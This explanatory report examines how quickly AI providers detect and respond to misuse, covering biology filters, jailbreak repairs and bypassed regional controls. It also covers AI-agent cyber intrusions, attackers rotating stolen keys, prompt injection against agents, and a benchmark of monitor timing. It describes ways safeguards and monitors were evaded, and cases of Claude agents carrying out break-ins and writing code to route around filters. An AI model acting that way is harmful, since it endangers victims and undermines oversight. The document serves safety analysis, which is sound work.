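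When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic can have a language model write many variations of it and train a new classifier to recognise them. Anthropic says building the classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another 1 to 2 hours. A repair could therefore be ready in under three hours, but deploying it sometimes takes days. If the attack exposes a deeper weakness, Anthropic may need a new kind of defence, which it expects to take weeks to months.

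Anthropic tested this approach on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks on its classifiers. It trained a classifier on variations of the older attacks and tried it on the newer ones, whose success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. The false alarm rate on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, which Anthropic thought it could reduce with more examples of harmless advanced biology.

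With repairs this fast, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every 5 to 10. If each repair takes three days, that estimate holds only if new public jailbreaks appear at least 15 to 30 days apart. If each takes ten days, they must appear at least 50 to 100 days apart.

By this estimate, a public jailbreak would work on 10 to 20 days of a 100-day project. Such limited access would seriously hinder someone who needs help at particular moments, such as when an experiment fails. It would hinder someone much less if they could save up 40 questions and ask them all on one day when a jailbreak works. The estimate is therefore reassuring only if the help has to be spread out over the project.

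Nine months later, Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, which was better than it had expected. But jailbreaks reported through the bounty program and by outside testers had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. It had also given offline monitoring a lower priority because the results had not been "actionable enough". This is surprising, since offline monitoring should work best when a harm takes months, as this one supposedly does. The company has since moved back towards using stored data, first with 30-day retention for Fable 5, and by September it was calling data retention necessary for safe access in biology.

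Some users with a legitimate need get an exemption from the filter. Anthropic vets them first, so part of the check happens before they ask their first question. Until November 2025, an exemption covered a whole organisation. Since then, large organisations have had to request exemptions for the individual employees who need them. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. Users with US security clearances could reach an unfiltered version on classified government networks. Anthropic keeps monitoring exempt users and can switch the filter back on if it suspects misuse.

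### When the filter was off

For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters were not running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, which Anthropic disclosed in August. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged conversations. About 50,000 people had access during that time. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers.

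Anthropic had regularly tested whether its filters blocked the same prompts on its own service and on two cloud platforms. It had not considered the contractor platforms a risk, so its February report did not cover them.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had written on the platforms in that period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but almost all came from Anthropic's own teams or from attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found a handful with possible dual-use content but no clearly concerning misuse. This review was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed. The review gave Anthropic some confidence that no disaster was under way, but if staff had found a dangerous answer from the first month, the user would already have had it for most of a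 year.

A separate incident on the same platforms shows that a fast reaction can hide slow detection. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biology filters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is the reaction time in Schwartau's terms. But detection had taken several weeks, during which the access stayed open, and it came only through a tip from outside.

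### How long does useful help take?

Much of the case for slower safeguards depends on the assumption that novices need help over a long period. Anthropic repeated its doubts about that assumption in February 2026. If a novice could get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone, Anthropic would still expect its filters to reduce the risk, because they are designed to block brief requests too, but it would be less confident in them.

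Anthropic's own trials show that models can help with planning in much less than a month. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Without safeguards, the average was 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4, about two and a half times the internet-only average.

Participants in the Opus 4 trial only wrote plans and did no laboratory work, yet all of them made critical errors. Anthropic says that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, the practical skill that people don't pick up from written instructions. The errors support the assumption that people would need sustained guidance, but Opus 4 is from 2025, and by August 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

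A smaller trial tested what happens when novices have a working jailbreak. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology into three equal groups. One could use only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the last had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. Participants had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems.

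This suggests that some jailbreaks make answers too poor to give novices much practical help. But with eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that the result applies to others.

The best argument that a short interaction could be enough is that it could remove the last obstacle for an attacker who has solved all but one or a few problems. The blogger thezvi (2026) makes this argument in *Anthropic Risk Report*, while agreeing that sustained help probably adds more risk than a single conversation. Anthropic's specialists had also described steps where people get stuck, but Anthropic concluded from them that people would need to return for help repeatedly.

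Both can be right about different people. A complete beginner faces many obstacles and may not know which questions to ask, while someone with partial expertise may need only one answer. thezvi also mentions a study of models from 2025 that found an uplift of 1.42 times, which he does not find very worrying. But an average is not very informative about timing. If most participants gain almost nothing and a few get past the problem that was stopping them, the average can be small even though a single session matters a great deal to those few.

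If one session is enough, a jailbreak that lasts an afternoon can be as harmful as one that lasts a month.

### Five cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released in September 2026, describes five cases in which scientists working in biology got around the company's controls and used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and their work could have served medicine as well as weapons. Unlike the novices in Anthropic's threat model, they already had training, and some probably had access to laboratories.

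In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The classifier also blocked all related exchanges. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life science researchers hidden access to Claude. The platform disguised its users' location and relied on a service with zero data retention.

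The real-time block had stopped Claude from helping with the application, but the later bans were less effective. Anthropic closed the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days and changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents about it that emphasised how the changes to the virus weakened it.

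Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards. Anthropic discovered the activity in May. It estimates that the help was mostly clerical and well below what a stronger model could have given. The case fits the long, repeated use that Anthropic predicts in its threat model, yet it went on for weeks before anyone noticed.

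The third case was much faster. A reseller had passed tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen customers to Claude within days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It was about how pox viruses evade the immune system, and included the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filter did not block it, because the proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus. Anthropic says the knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or enhance a virus's ability to evade the immune system. A review that evening could have led to a ban, but the customer would already have had the finished application.

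In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes. One researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and proteins vague in progress reports. The filters let most of the work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Anthropic banned these accounts in May for evading its regional restrictions.

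Of the five cases, the filter fully blocked the requests that exposed the first, pushed the second onto weaker models, and let through most or all of the requests in the other three. Anthropic selected these cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often its filters fail, but they show that checking an answer before delivery doesn't help when the check can't reveal what the answer is for. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, which gives some idea of how many harmless projects a reviewer has to rule out.

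Slower investigations can still be valuable after the answers have gone out. Investigators found the platform behind the first case, which a filter that reads one exchange at a time could not have done. Anthropic shared what it learned about that platform with other AI companies and government authorities. If a project still has months of laboratory work ahead, those recipients may be able to act on a warning long after it is too late for the provider to withhold the answers.

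### Checking the user as well as the question

Anthropic concluded from these cases that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. Fable 5 is available to the general public, so Anthropic launched it with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to the less capable Opus 5. This let Anthropic release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise filter. An update on 7 August cut the number of requests sent to Opus 5 by about 85%, mainly by letting Fable 5 answer more everyday questions about health and biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

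Opus 5 drafted the pox virus application in about an hour, so sending a request to a weaker model reduces the help a user gets but may not prevent it. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as capable of helping with known biological or chemical weapons, though not new ones, so the model needs its own real-time filter.

Professional biologists can't yet use Fable models for research or drug development. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic is working with the US government on a program that gives life scientists access to its more powerful Mythos models, and the first participants have enrolled. The newest Mythos model is available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

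In addition to its real-time checks, OpenAI vets institutions for access to a less restricted version of its services through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Before approving an institution, it reviews the institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards make legitimate work difficult for some researchers.

Vetting doesn't depend on guessing someone's purpose from a single question, and it can take weeks without delaying an answer. But it checks the applicant, who may not be the person sending the requests. If someone steals an exempt researcher's API key, their requests appear to come from a trusted user and face fewer real-time checks, so the slower monitors may have to detect the misuse.

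## Cyberattacks and the speed of an intrusion

Slower monitoring is more likely to stop a cyberattack than the misuse of biological knowledge. Someone who asks how to make a weapon can use the answers without returning to the model. Many computer attackers now use a model throughout a break-in, so closing their account can interrupt the attack. But the attack may last only hours. In one case Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

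### What a provider can see

An intrusion usually has four stages. The attacker first searches for weaknesses, such as outdated software on a machine reachable from the internet. They then get in by exploiting a flaw or logging in with a stolen password. They spread from the first machine through the network until they reach something valuable, and finally they steal or destroy data. Some attackers spend weeks beforehand preparing malware (harmful software) and other tools.

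How much of an intrusion a provider sees depends on what the attacker uses the model for. If an AI agent carries out the break-in, every command it writes and every result it reads passes through the provider's systems. If the attacker only asks the model for malware and then uses it by hand, the provider sees nothing of the attack after the model delivers the code.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that the banned users used AI at every stage of an attack, from the first search to the final damage. The most common use was making tools such as malware, which occurred in 67.3% of the accounts. Some of those users may also have had AI's help in using the tools, so Anthropic's evidence about them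 didn't necessarily end when the tools were delivered.

Even a complete record of commands can leave it unclear whether an intrusion is criminal. Companies hire security specialists to attack their networks, and these specialists scan and break in much as criminals do. The evidence tends to get clearer later in the intrusion, because a tester may need to show that customer records can be accessed but has little reason to copy millions of them. A provider that waits for clear evidence therefore has less time to stop the intrusion.

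### How long each stage takes

Two security companies regularly publish measurements of intrusions. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an attacker's entry and their move to a second system. Mandiant (2026), which is part of Google, bases its figures on its own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, also gives figures in *M-Trends 2026* for dwell time, which is how long an attacker is inside a network before anyone detects them.

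| Interval | Time in 2025 | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| From entry to a second system, criminal groups | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike |
| From entry to hand-off to another group | 22 seconds (median) | Kutscher |
| From entry to detection, all investigations | 14 days (median) | Kutscher |
| From entry to detection, espionage | 122 days (median) | Kutscher |

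CrowdStrike says breakouts became 65% faster in a year, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. Theft can also start before an attacker has spread far. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) mentions an intrusion in which the attacker began taking data within four minutes of entry.

The 22-second figure applies to attacks in which one group breaks in and passes its access to another. This happened in only 9% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The median time to hand-off was over eight hours in 2022. It is now so short because the first group often installs the second group's software while breaking in. The figure marks when the second group can start work, which may be well before it does any damage.

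Median dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its detection, rose from 11 days to 14 in the same year that criminals became quicker to spread through networks. A victim with a dwell time of 14 days didn't necessarily have 14 days to prevent the theft, since the attacker may have taken everything on the first day.

Most of these measurements also describe attacks in which AI played a minor role. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The best evidence on intrusions that a model carried out comes from the AI companies' own investigations.

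### Three operations and their missing dates

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the practical work.

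Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. A handful of break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began or when it banned the first and last accounts, so outsiders can't calculate its response time.

It does give times for some of the work. In one example, Claude took 1 to 4 hours to search a target, find a flaw, get in and look around, and a human spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, with 5 to 20 minutes of human review. Claude's work in the two examples adds up to 3 to 10 hours, not counting the spread through the network between them. An operator who still had a working account could carry out several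 such intrusions during a ten-day investigation.

The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it gives even fewer dates. One group of cases involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. In one breach, they went from entry to bulk theft in only hours. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations at the victim's expense.

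In the remaining case, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. This person worked alone for a month, using only stolen keys, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

| Operation | Activity began | Anthropic noticed | Accounts closed | Already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign | No date given | Mid-September 2025 | During the following ten days | A handful of successful break-ins |
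| ShinyHunters affiliates | No date given | No date given | No date given | Several large thefts, one provider's breach exposing about 200 of its customers |
| Lone hacktivist | Spring 2026 | No date given | No date given | 12 to 26 gigabytes stolen, and people's political ties searchable on the dark web |

The three weeks and the month may partly reflect time that Anthropic spent investigating rather than slow detection, and the owner of the stolen key may have been the one who cancelled it. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, which are unlikely to include an account that it closed after ten minutes. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that the company gives no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. The cases therefore show that some attackers had plenty of time, but not how often this happens.

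### OpenAI's rules for suspicious activity

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the rules for API access to models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its own risk policy, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. Automated systems look for suspicious activity. If the activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model, and further requests then return an error.

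A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach a unique identifier to each end user's requests. OpenAI may then suspend only the user who caused the alarm, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, so one user's attempted break-in could cut off all the company's other users.

Identifiers protect innocent users, but they don't necessarily make the response faster. Human review takes time, and a warning gives an attacker a reason to hurry or move elsewhere.

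OpenAI can suspend a user or the organisation once activity passes the thresholds. For customers with zero data retention, it can also block individual requests, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer. Since OpenAI doesn't keep these customers' traffic for later review, it makes sense to act on more of it immediately.

Customers can appeal to OpenAI's support staff to regain access before a seven-day suspension ends. Seven days is much longer than most of the timed intrusions above, so an attacker couldn't use a suspended account to finish one. But the rules don't specify the thresholds or how soon a suspension follows after activity crosses them. If the review takes a day, a three-hour attack will be over before the suspension begins.

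OpenAI can also respond without closing an account. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says the company may block an answer or send a request to a less capable model. These measures can take effect at the next request, and using them by mistake harms the user less than a mistaken suspension does. OpenAI believes no system can guarantee complete prevention without severely harming defensive work, so it doesn't block everything suspicious.

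### Where a late response still helps

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. As with an answer about biology, the attacker keeps it after the account closes. The software's maker can still release a patch, but often too late. Kutscher estimates that attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch came out. In October 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, to its list of flaws under active attack. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, reports that five days earlier the agency had not seen anyone exploit them.

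That argues for checking exploits before delivery. But a model rarely writes a new exploit in one answer, so a slower monitor has some time to detect the work leading up to it. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose agents examined security products, wrote attack code, tested it on copies of those products in a laboratory and revised it until it worked. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. Closing the account on the first day would probably have prevented most of them. At that rate, a weekly review would have come after about two or three had been found.

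This extra time is shrinking. OpenAI found that, on 20 recent flaws in a browser component, Astra built working exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text. As models need fewer steps to write an exploit, the exchange becomes more like an ordinary question and answer, and the provider has to rely more on real-time blocking.

A provider can respond more slowly while an agent is still searching for weaknesses, because scanning a network does little damage by itself. In Anthropic's espionage example, the quickest run took about an hour from the first scan to a foothold inside the target. A provider that stopped the agent within 20 or 30 minutes would probably have prevented the entry. But scanning is hard to recognise as an attack, because a hired security tester's agent would begin the same way.

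The hypothetical monitor in the deadline example needed up to 16.5 minutes with human review and 6.5 without. Both times are shorter than CrowdStrike's 29-minute average breakout time, but even 6.5 minutes is too slow for the attacker who started stealing data within four minutes or the one who spread in 27 seconds. If a few slow intrusions pull up the average, more than half of all breakouts could take less than 29 minutes.

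The provider may have more time to respond if the same account did the scanning, because it can detect the scanning before the entry. An attacker who buys access from someone else, or logs in with a stolen password, may give no such warning. In 2025, 30% of the ransomware attacks that Mandiant investigated began with access from an earlier break-in. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. A monitor that scores an agent's work token by token, like the Iris Cyber Probe, could raise an alert within seconds, but requiring human review before a suspension would lose that advantage.

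Data theft usually takes longer, so stopping it partway can save much of the data. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let someone into an account without a password, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. If they worked at a steady rate, stopping them after 17 hours would have prevented about half of the thefts.

| Account suspended after | Token sets already taken | Share of the total |
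|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 60 | 3% |
| 6 hours | about 370 | 18% |
| 24 hours | about 1,480 | 71% |
| 34 hours | about 2,100 | 100% |

Suspension after six hours would have protected more than four fifths of the tokens. But tokens grant access to systems, so the attackers might already have been able to use the first 60 to enter several companies, either by hand or with another model.

A late response helps much less when attackers destroy data. Ransomware victims could once hope to restore their files from a backup, but Kutscher describes groups that now delete the backups too. If an agent has permission to delete backups, a provider can prevent the loss only by checking the command before it runs. OpenAI similarly advises customers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to compare every proposed action with what the agent is allowed to do, and to block the action if that check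 isn't available.

An AI company can still help days after the theft if it warns the victim, since closing the attacker's account doesn't remove the attacker from the victim's network. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic found signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams for longer-term use. Only 52% of the organisations in Mandiant's investigations first found evidence of the intrusion themselves. Espionage intrusions go undetected for a median of 122 days, so a provider that finds the victim's name in a weekly review may well be the first to tell them.

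### The attacks of October 2026

Security specialists called October 2026 "Black October" after a wave of attacks, many involving AI. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, describes the best-documented campaign. On 25 September, a Chinese-speaking hacker gave a group of AI agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions. By mid-October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. They appeared to use a mix of Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at a total cost of about $5,000.

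A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours, including the search for a way in. CrowdStrike's 29 minutes aren't comparable because they are counted from entry. At 23 hours per intrusion, the agents' main advantage seems to have been their number. Agents can work on many websites at once, which matters because a person who needs a day to break into one can't attack a thousand.

Over about three weeks, the campaign breached roughly five companies a day. At that pace, if the hacker couldn't continue elsewhere, stopping the agents after one day would have prevented almost all of the breaches, while stopping them after a week would have been too late for about a third. Reuters doesn't report which model did which part of the work, or when either provider noticed. A researcher at the security firm NorForge found the campaign because the hacker had left the control software exposed on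 the internet.

It's also unclear how much harm the breaches did. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and another victim, SharkNinja, said the affected site held only product support information.

The evidence for a wider surge in attacks is mixed. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) summarises a Reuters survey of 16 security providers. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, saw three times as many attacks as in October 2025, and Kroll saw 72% more. Sophos and Huntress saw no overall increase, and Rapid7 had 41% more incidents but no more severe ones. The firms counted incidents whether or not AI played a part, and Lake notes that human error caused some of the month's events.

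The survey's most worrying finding for response timing is that the specialists who help victims can run out of capacity. On 29 October, Sygnia reached full capacity and turned away as many victims in one day as in the whole first half of the year. A warning from an AI provider is less useful if the company that receives it can't find anyone to remove the attacker. Stopping the agent early therefore matters more when these specialists are busy, because any later damage takes longer to repair.

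### When a suspended attacker comes back

Closing an account achieves little if the attacker can open another and continue. The group that searched security products for flaws saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, so a new session could resume in the middle of a campaign.

Suppose an intrusion takes an agent six hours of work. Each new account takes 15 minutes to set up, and the agent then continues where it stopped.

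| Each account lasts | Accounts needed | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 6 | 7 hours 15 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 36 | 14 hours 45 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 180 | 50 hours 45 minutes |

A provider that takes an hour to close each account barely slows the attacker down. Closing each account after ten minutes more than doubles the length of the attack and forces the attacker to use 36 accounts, which gives the victim longer to notice and the provider more chances to see a pattern. This only works if the monitor can detect the attack that quickly on each new account. If detection takes two hours, the attacker needs only three accounts.

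The calculation is too favourable to the provider if the attacker already has a supply of accounts. The hacktivist's software switched among stolen keys and mixed the attack with the owners' normal traffic. Another criminal group broke into an AI company's testing system, stole the company's keys and automatically switched to them from its own. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. An attacker with enough spare keys avoids the 15-minute wait and is limited only by the number of keys.

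Suspending a stolen key also cuts off its rightful owner. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) describes how Anthropic began locking people out after malware on their devices stole their logins. Even resetting a login may not keep the thief out for long. In one scheme that Anthropic investigated, the malware stayed on the victim's device and sent each new login to the thief. A provider has to recognise the attack itself, for example by its targets or methods, to stop the next account sooner. After banning the group that studied security products, Anthropic added monitoring for related activity, but it doesn't say how quickly this catches a returning user.

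The attacker may also change models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agent had accidentally exposed its files online. He had made limited use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex but used DeepSeek for his automated attacks. OpenAI confirmed that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, its safeguards had refused requests and disabled an account it believes was his. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed him towards the most permissive model.

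This was a success for OpenAI, but the attacks continued. The automated attacks failed, though Unit 42 attributes this to how the targets had configured their software, and weaker settings would have let the agent in. The hacker had more success working manually, stealing data from three organisations. He used DeepSeek through the company's own service, so the company could still monitor him, which would not have been possible if he had run a downloaded model.

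How much an attacker loses by switching models depends on the attack. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says attackers can turn to similarly capable open models, which may be harder to set up but cost less (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). The cyber cases in Anthropic's September report partly support this. None of them involved the company's stronger Fable or Mythos models, yet attackers using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus still stole data from large companies and governments. A somewhat weaker model may be good enough for intrusions like these.

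For the hardest attacks, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems, the choice of model probably matters more. The criminals who attacked thirty AI companies were trying to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. They tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

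## AI agents whose single actions cause harm

Many people now let AI agents read their email, pay their bills and manage their databases, and in those jobs a single action can do all the damage. An intrusion, by contrast, usually takes an agent many steps, so a monitor that reacts after ten minutes can still save some of the victim's data.

An agent acts through tool calls. The model writes a short request, such as to send a file to an address, and ordinary software carries it out, often within a second. An agent stealing 600 customer records by emailing one every two seconds would take 20 minutes, and stopping it after one minute would limit the loss to 30 records. If it sent all 600 in one attachment, the first call would complete the theft.

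The attacker may be the agent's user, or an outsider who hijacks the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in an email, web page or other material the agent reads. Newer models are better at ignoring such instructions. OpenAI reports a test in which the security company Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, sending hidden instructions costs almost nothing, so an attacker can make far more than 15 attempts.

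### Which actions someone can undo

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm in coding sessions partly by whether anyone can reverse it. On its 0-to-10 scale, a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live company database scores 7. A score of 10 means irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

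The same idea gives a rough deadline for other common actions.

| Action | Can the victim undo it? | Detection still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a scratch file | Yes | Days later |
| Deleting a database that has a backup | Mostly, apart from changes since the last backup | While the backup exists |
| Posting a password publicly | No, but the victim can change the password | Until someone uses it |
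| Giving an outsider access to a system | The access, but not what the outsider did with it | Until the outsider uses it |
| Paying a fraudster | Sometimes, if a bank can stop or return the payment | Until the money is out of reach |
| Emailing a confidential file to an outsider | No | Only before the call runs |

The wording of a command doesn't always show where it belongs in the table. For example, a command that returns code to its last saved version is harmless if everything has been saved, but otherwise destroys the unsaved changes. Anthropic therefore gives its reviewing model the current state of the code before such a command runs. The model also checks where an upload is going, because code routinely sent to a team's private storage would be leaked if it went to a public site.

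A company can also make an action easier to undo. If its email system holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, the monitor in the earlier example, which takes 6.5 minutes to respond, can stop a leak it would otherwise catch too late.

### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, built their benchmark to test whether monitors raise the alarm at the right moment. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of a user, an agent and the agent's tools. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 wrote most of the agents' messages and simulated the tools' responses, so nobody sent a real email or payment.

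The transcripts fall into four groups. The first has 1,165 multi-step jobs, about half of them decomposition attacks and half harmless. Another 582 transcripts repeat the attacks with harmless requests mixed in. The agent refuses partway through in 1,644 more. The remaining 2,828 contain a prompt injection, which the agent obeys about two thirds of the time.

Pramod and colleagues define a harm window for each completed attack. The window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes with the tool call that achieves the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

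Their main example is a decomposition attack in which a user wants financial data from a fictional company, InnovateCorp. The transcript has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71.

| Message | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts a phishing email meant to get employees' login details |
| 22 | Creates an email account to send it from |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email (the window opens) |
| 32 | Sends it to employees |
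| 41–44 | Reads the replies and saves the login details |
| 51 | Logs in to the company's employee portal |
| 67 | Announces that it will email the financial findings to the attacker |
| 68 | Makes the call that sends them (the window closes) |

This window is 44 messages long. The median is 10 messages for decomposition attacks and 2 for prompt injections. Those 2 messages are the agent's announcement of what it will do and the tool call that does it.

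A flag inside the window doesn't necessarily prevent all the harm. A monitor that first flagged the agent at message 60 would get full credit, even though the agent would already have the employees' passwords and have used one to log in. Only a flag between messages 25 and 32 would fall inside the window and still be early enough to keep the phishing email from reaching anyone.

The number of messages is also a poor measure of elapsed time. The simulated employees answer at once, but real ones might take hours, which would give a slow monitor time to act between messages 32 and 41. Messages 67 and 68 could still be seconds apart.

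### What the monitors caught

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Most used a language model that rated how suspicious each message was from 1 to 10. They set the thresholds so that a monitor flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. On decomposition attacks, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of harmful transcripts at some point, but only 14% to 50% when the first flag had to fall inside the window.

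The table shows four monitors that used Gemma 4.

| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: flagged at all | Decomposition: first flag in window | Injection: flagged at all | Injection: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, without context | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of all the tasks so far | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
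| Quotes that another model picked out | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks caught the most decomposition attacks but was useless against prompt injection. Even at its strictest threshold, it flagged 63% of the harmless injection transcripts. Those transcripts also contain a malicious instruction and are harmless only because the agent ignores it, so a monitor has to check the agent's actions to distinguish them from harmful ones.

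The window scores are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose each monitor's best threshold after seeing the results. When they fixed the threshold in advance, the quote-based monitor first flagged 38% of decomposition attacks inside the window, 52% too early, and 2% too late. It never flagged the other 8%.

Late flags are rare partly because the benchmark assumes that a flag takes effect before the agent's next action runs. But with a window of two messages, a monitor that works alongside the agent could recognise the attack at the first message and still respond after the tool call had finished. The good injection scores are therefore much stronger evidence for real-time blocking than for delayed detection.

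Blocking is also a reason to use small monitors, since they usually answer faster. Pramod and colleagues tested different sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 as the monitor that judges actions in context. On prompt injections, which leave the least time to respond, the version with 2 billion parameters placed its first flag inside the window 26% of the time, compared with 94% for the version with 27 billion. On decomposition attacks, the gap was much smaller (47% and 52%).

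A provider would also struggle to accept a monitor that stops one harmless job in ten. Pramod and colleagues set the limit at 10% of harmless jobs stopped because most monitors could meet it. When they tried a 2% limit with three main Gemma monitors on both kinds of attack, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold.

### Whether an early flag is a failure

Flags raised before the window opened account for almost all of the gap between overall and timely detection. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of these early flags. Eighteen were for preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's login details. Two were for steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner, and one had no good reason behind it.

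Pramod and colleagues give no credit for early flags, since stopping an agent too soon disrupts its work. That seems too strict for a decomposition attack, because all of these transcripts turned harmful and the 10% limit already accounts for the harmless users whom a monitor interrupts. In the phishing example, stopping the agent at message 14 would have prevented everything that followed.

A human reviewer may not believe an early flag. The only evidence at message 14 is a draft email, which a company might also write to teach its staff to recognise phishing. A reviewer who dismisses the alert may pay less attention to the next one. Holding the agent's next outgoing email for a closer look is therefore a better response to the draft than closing the account.

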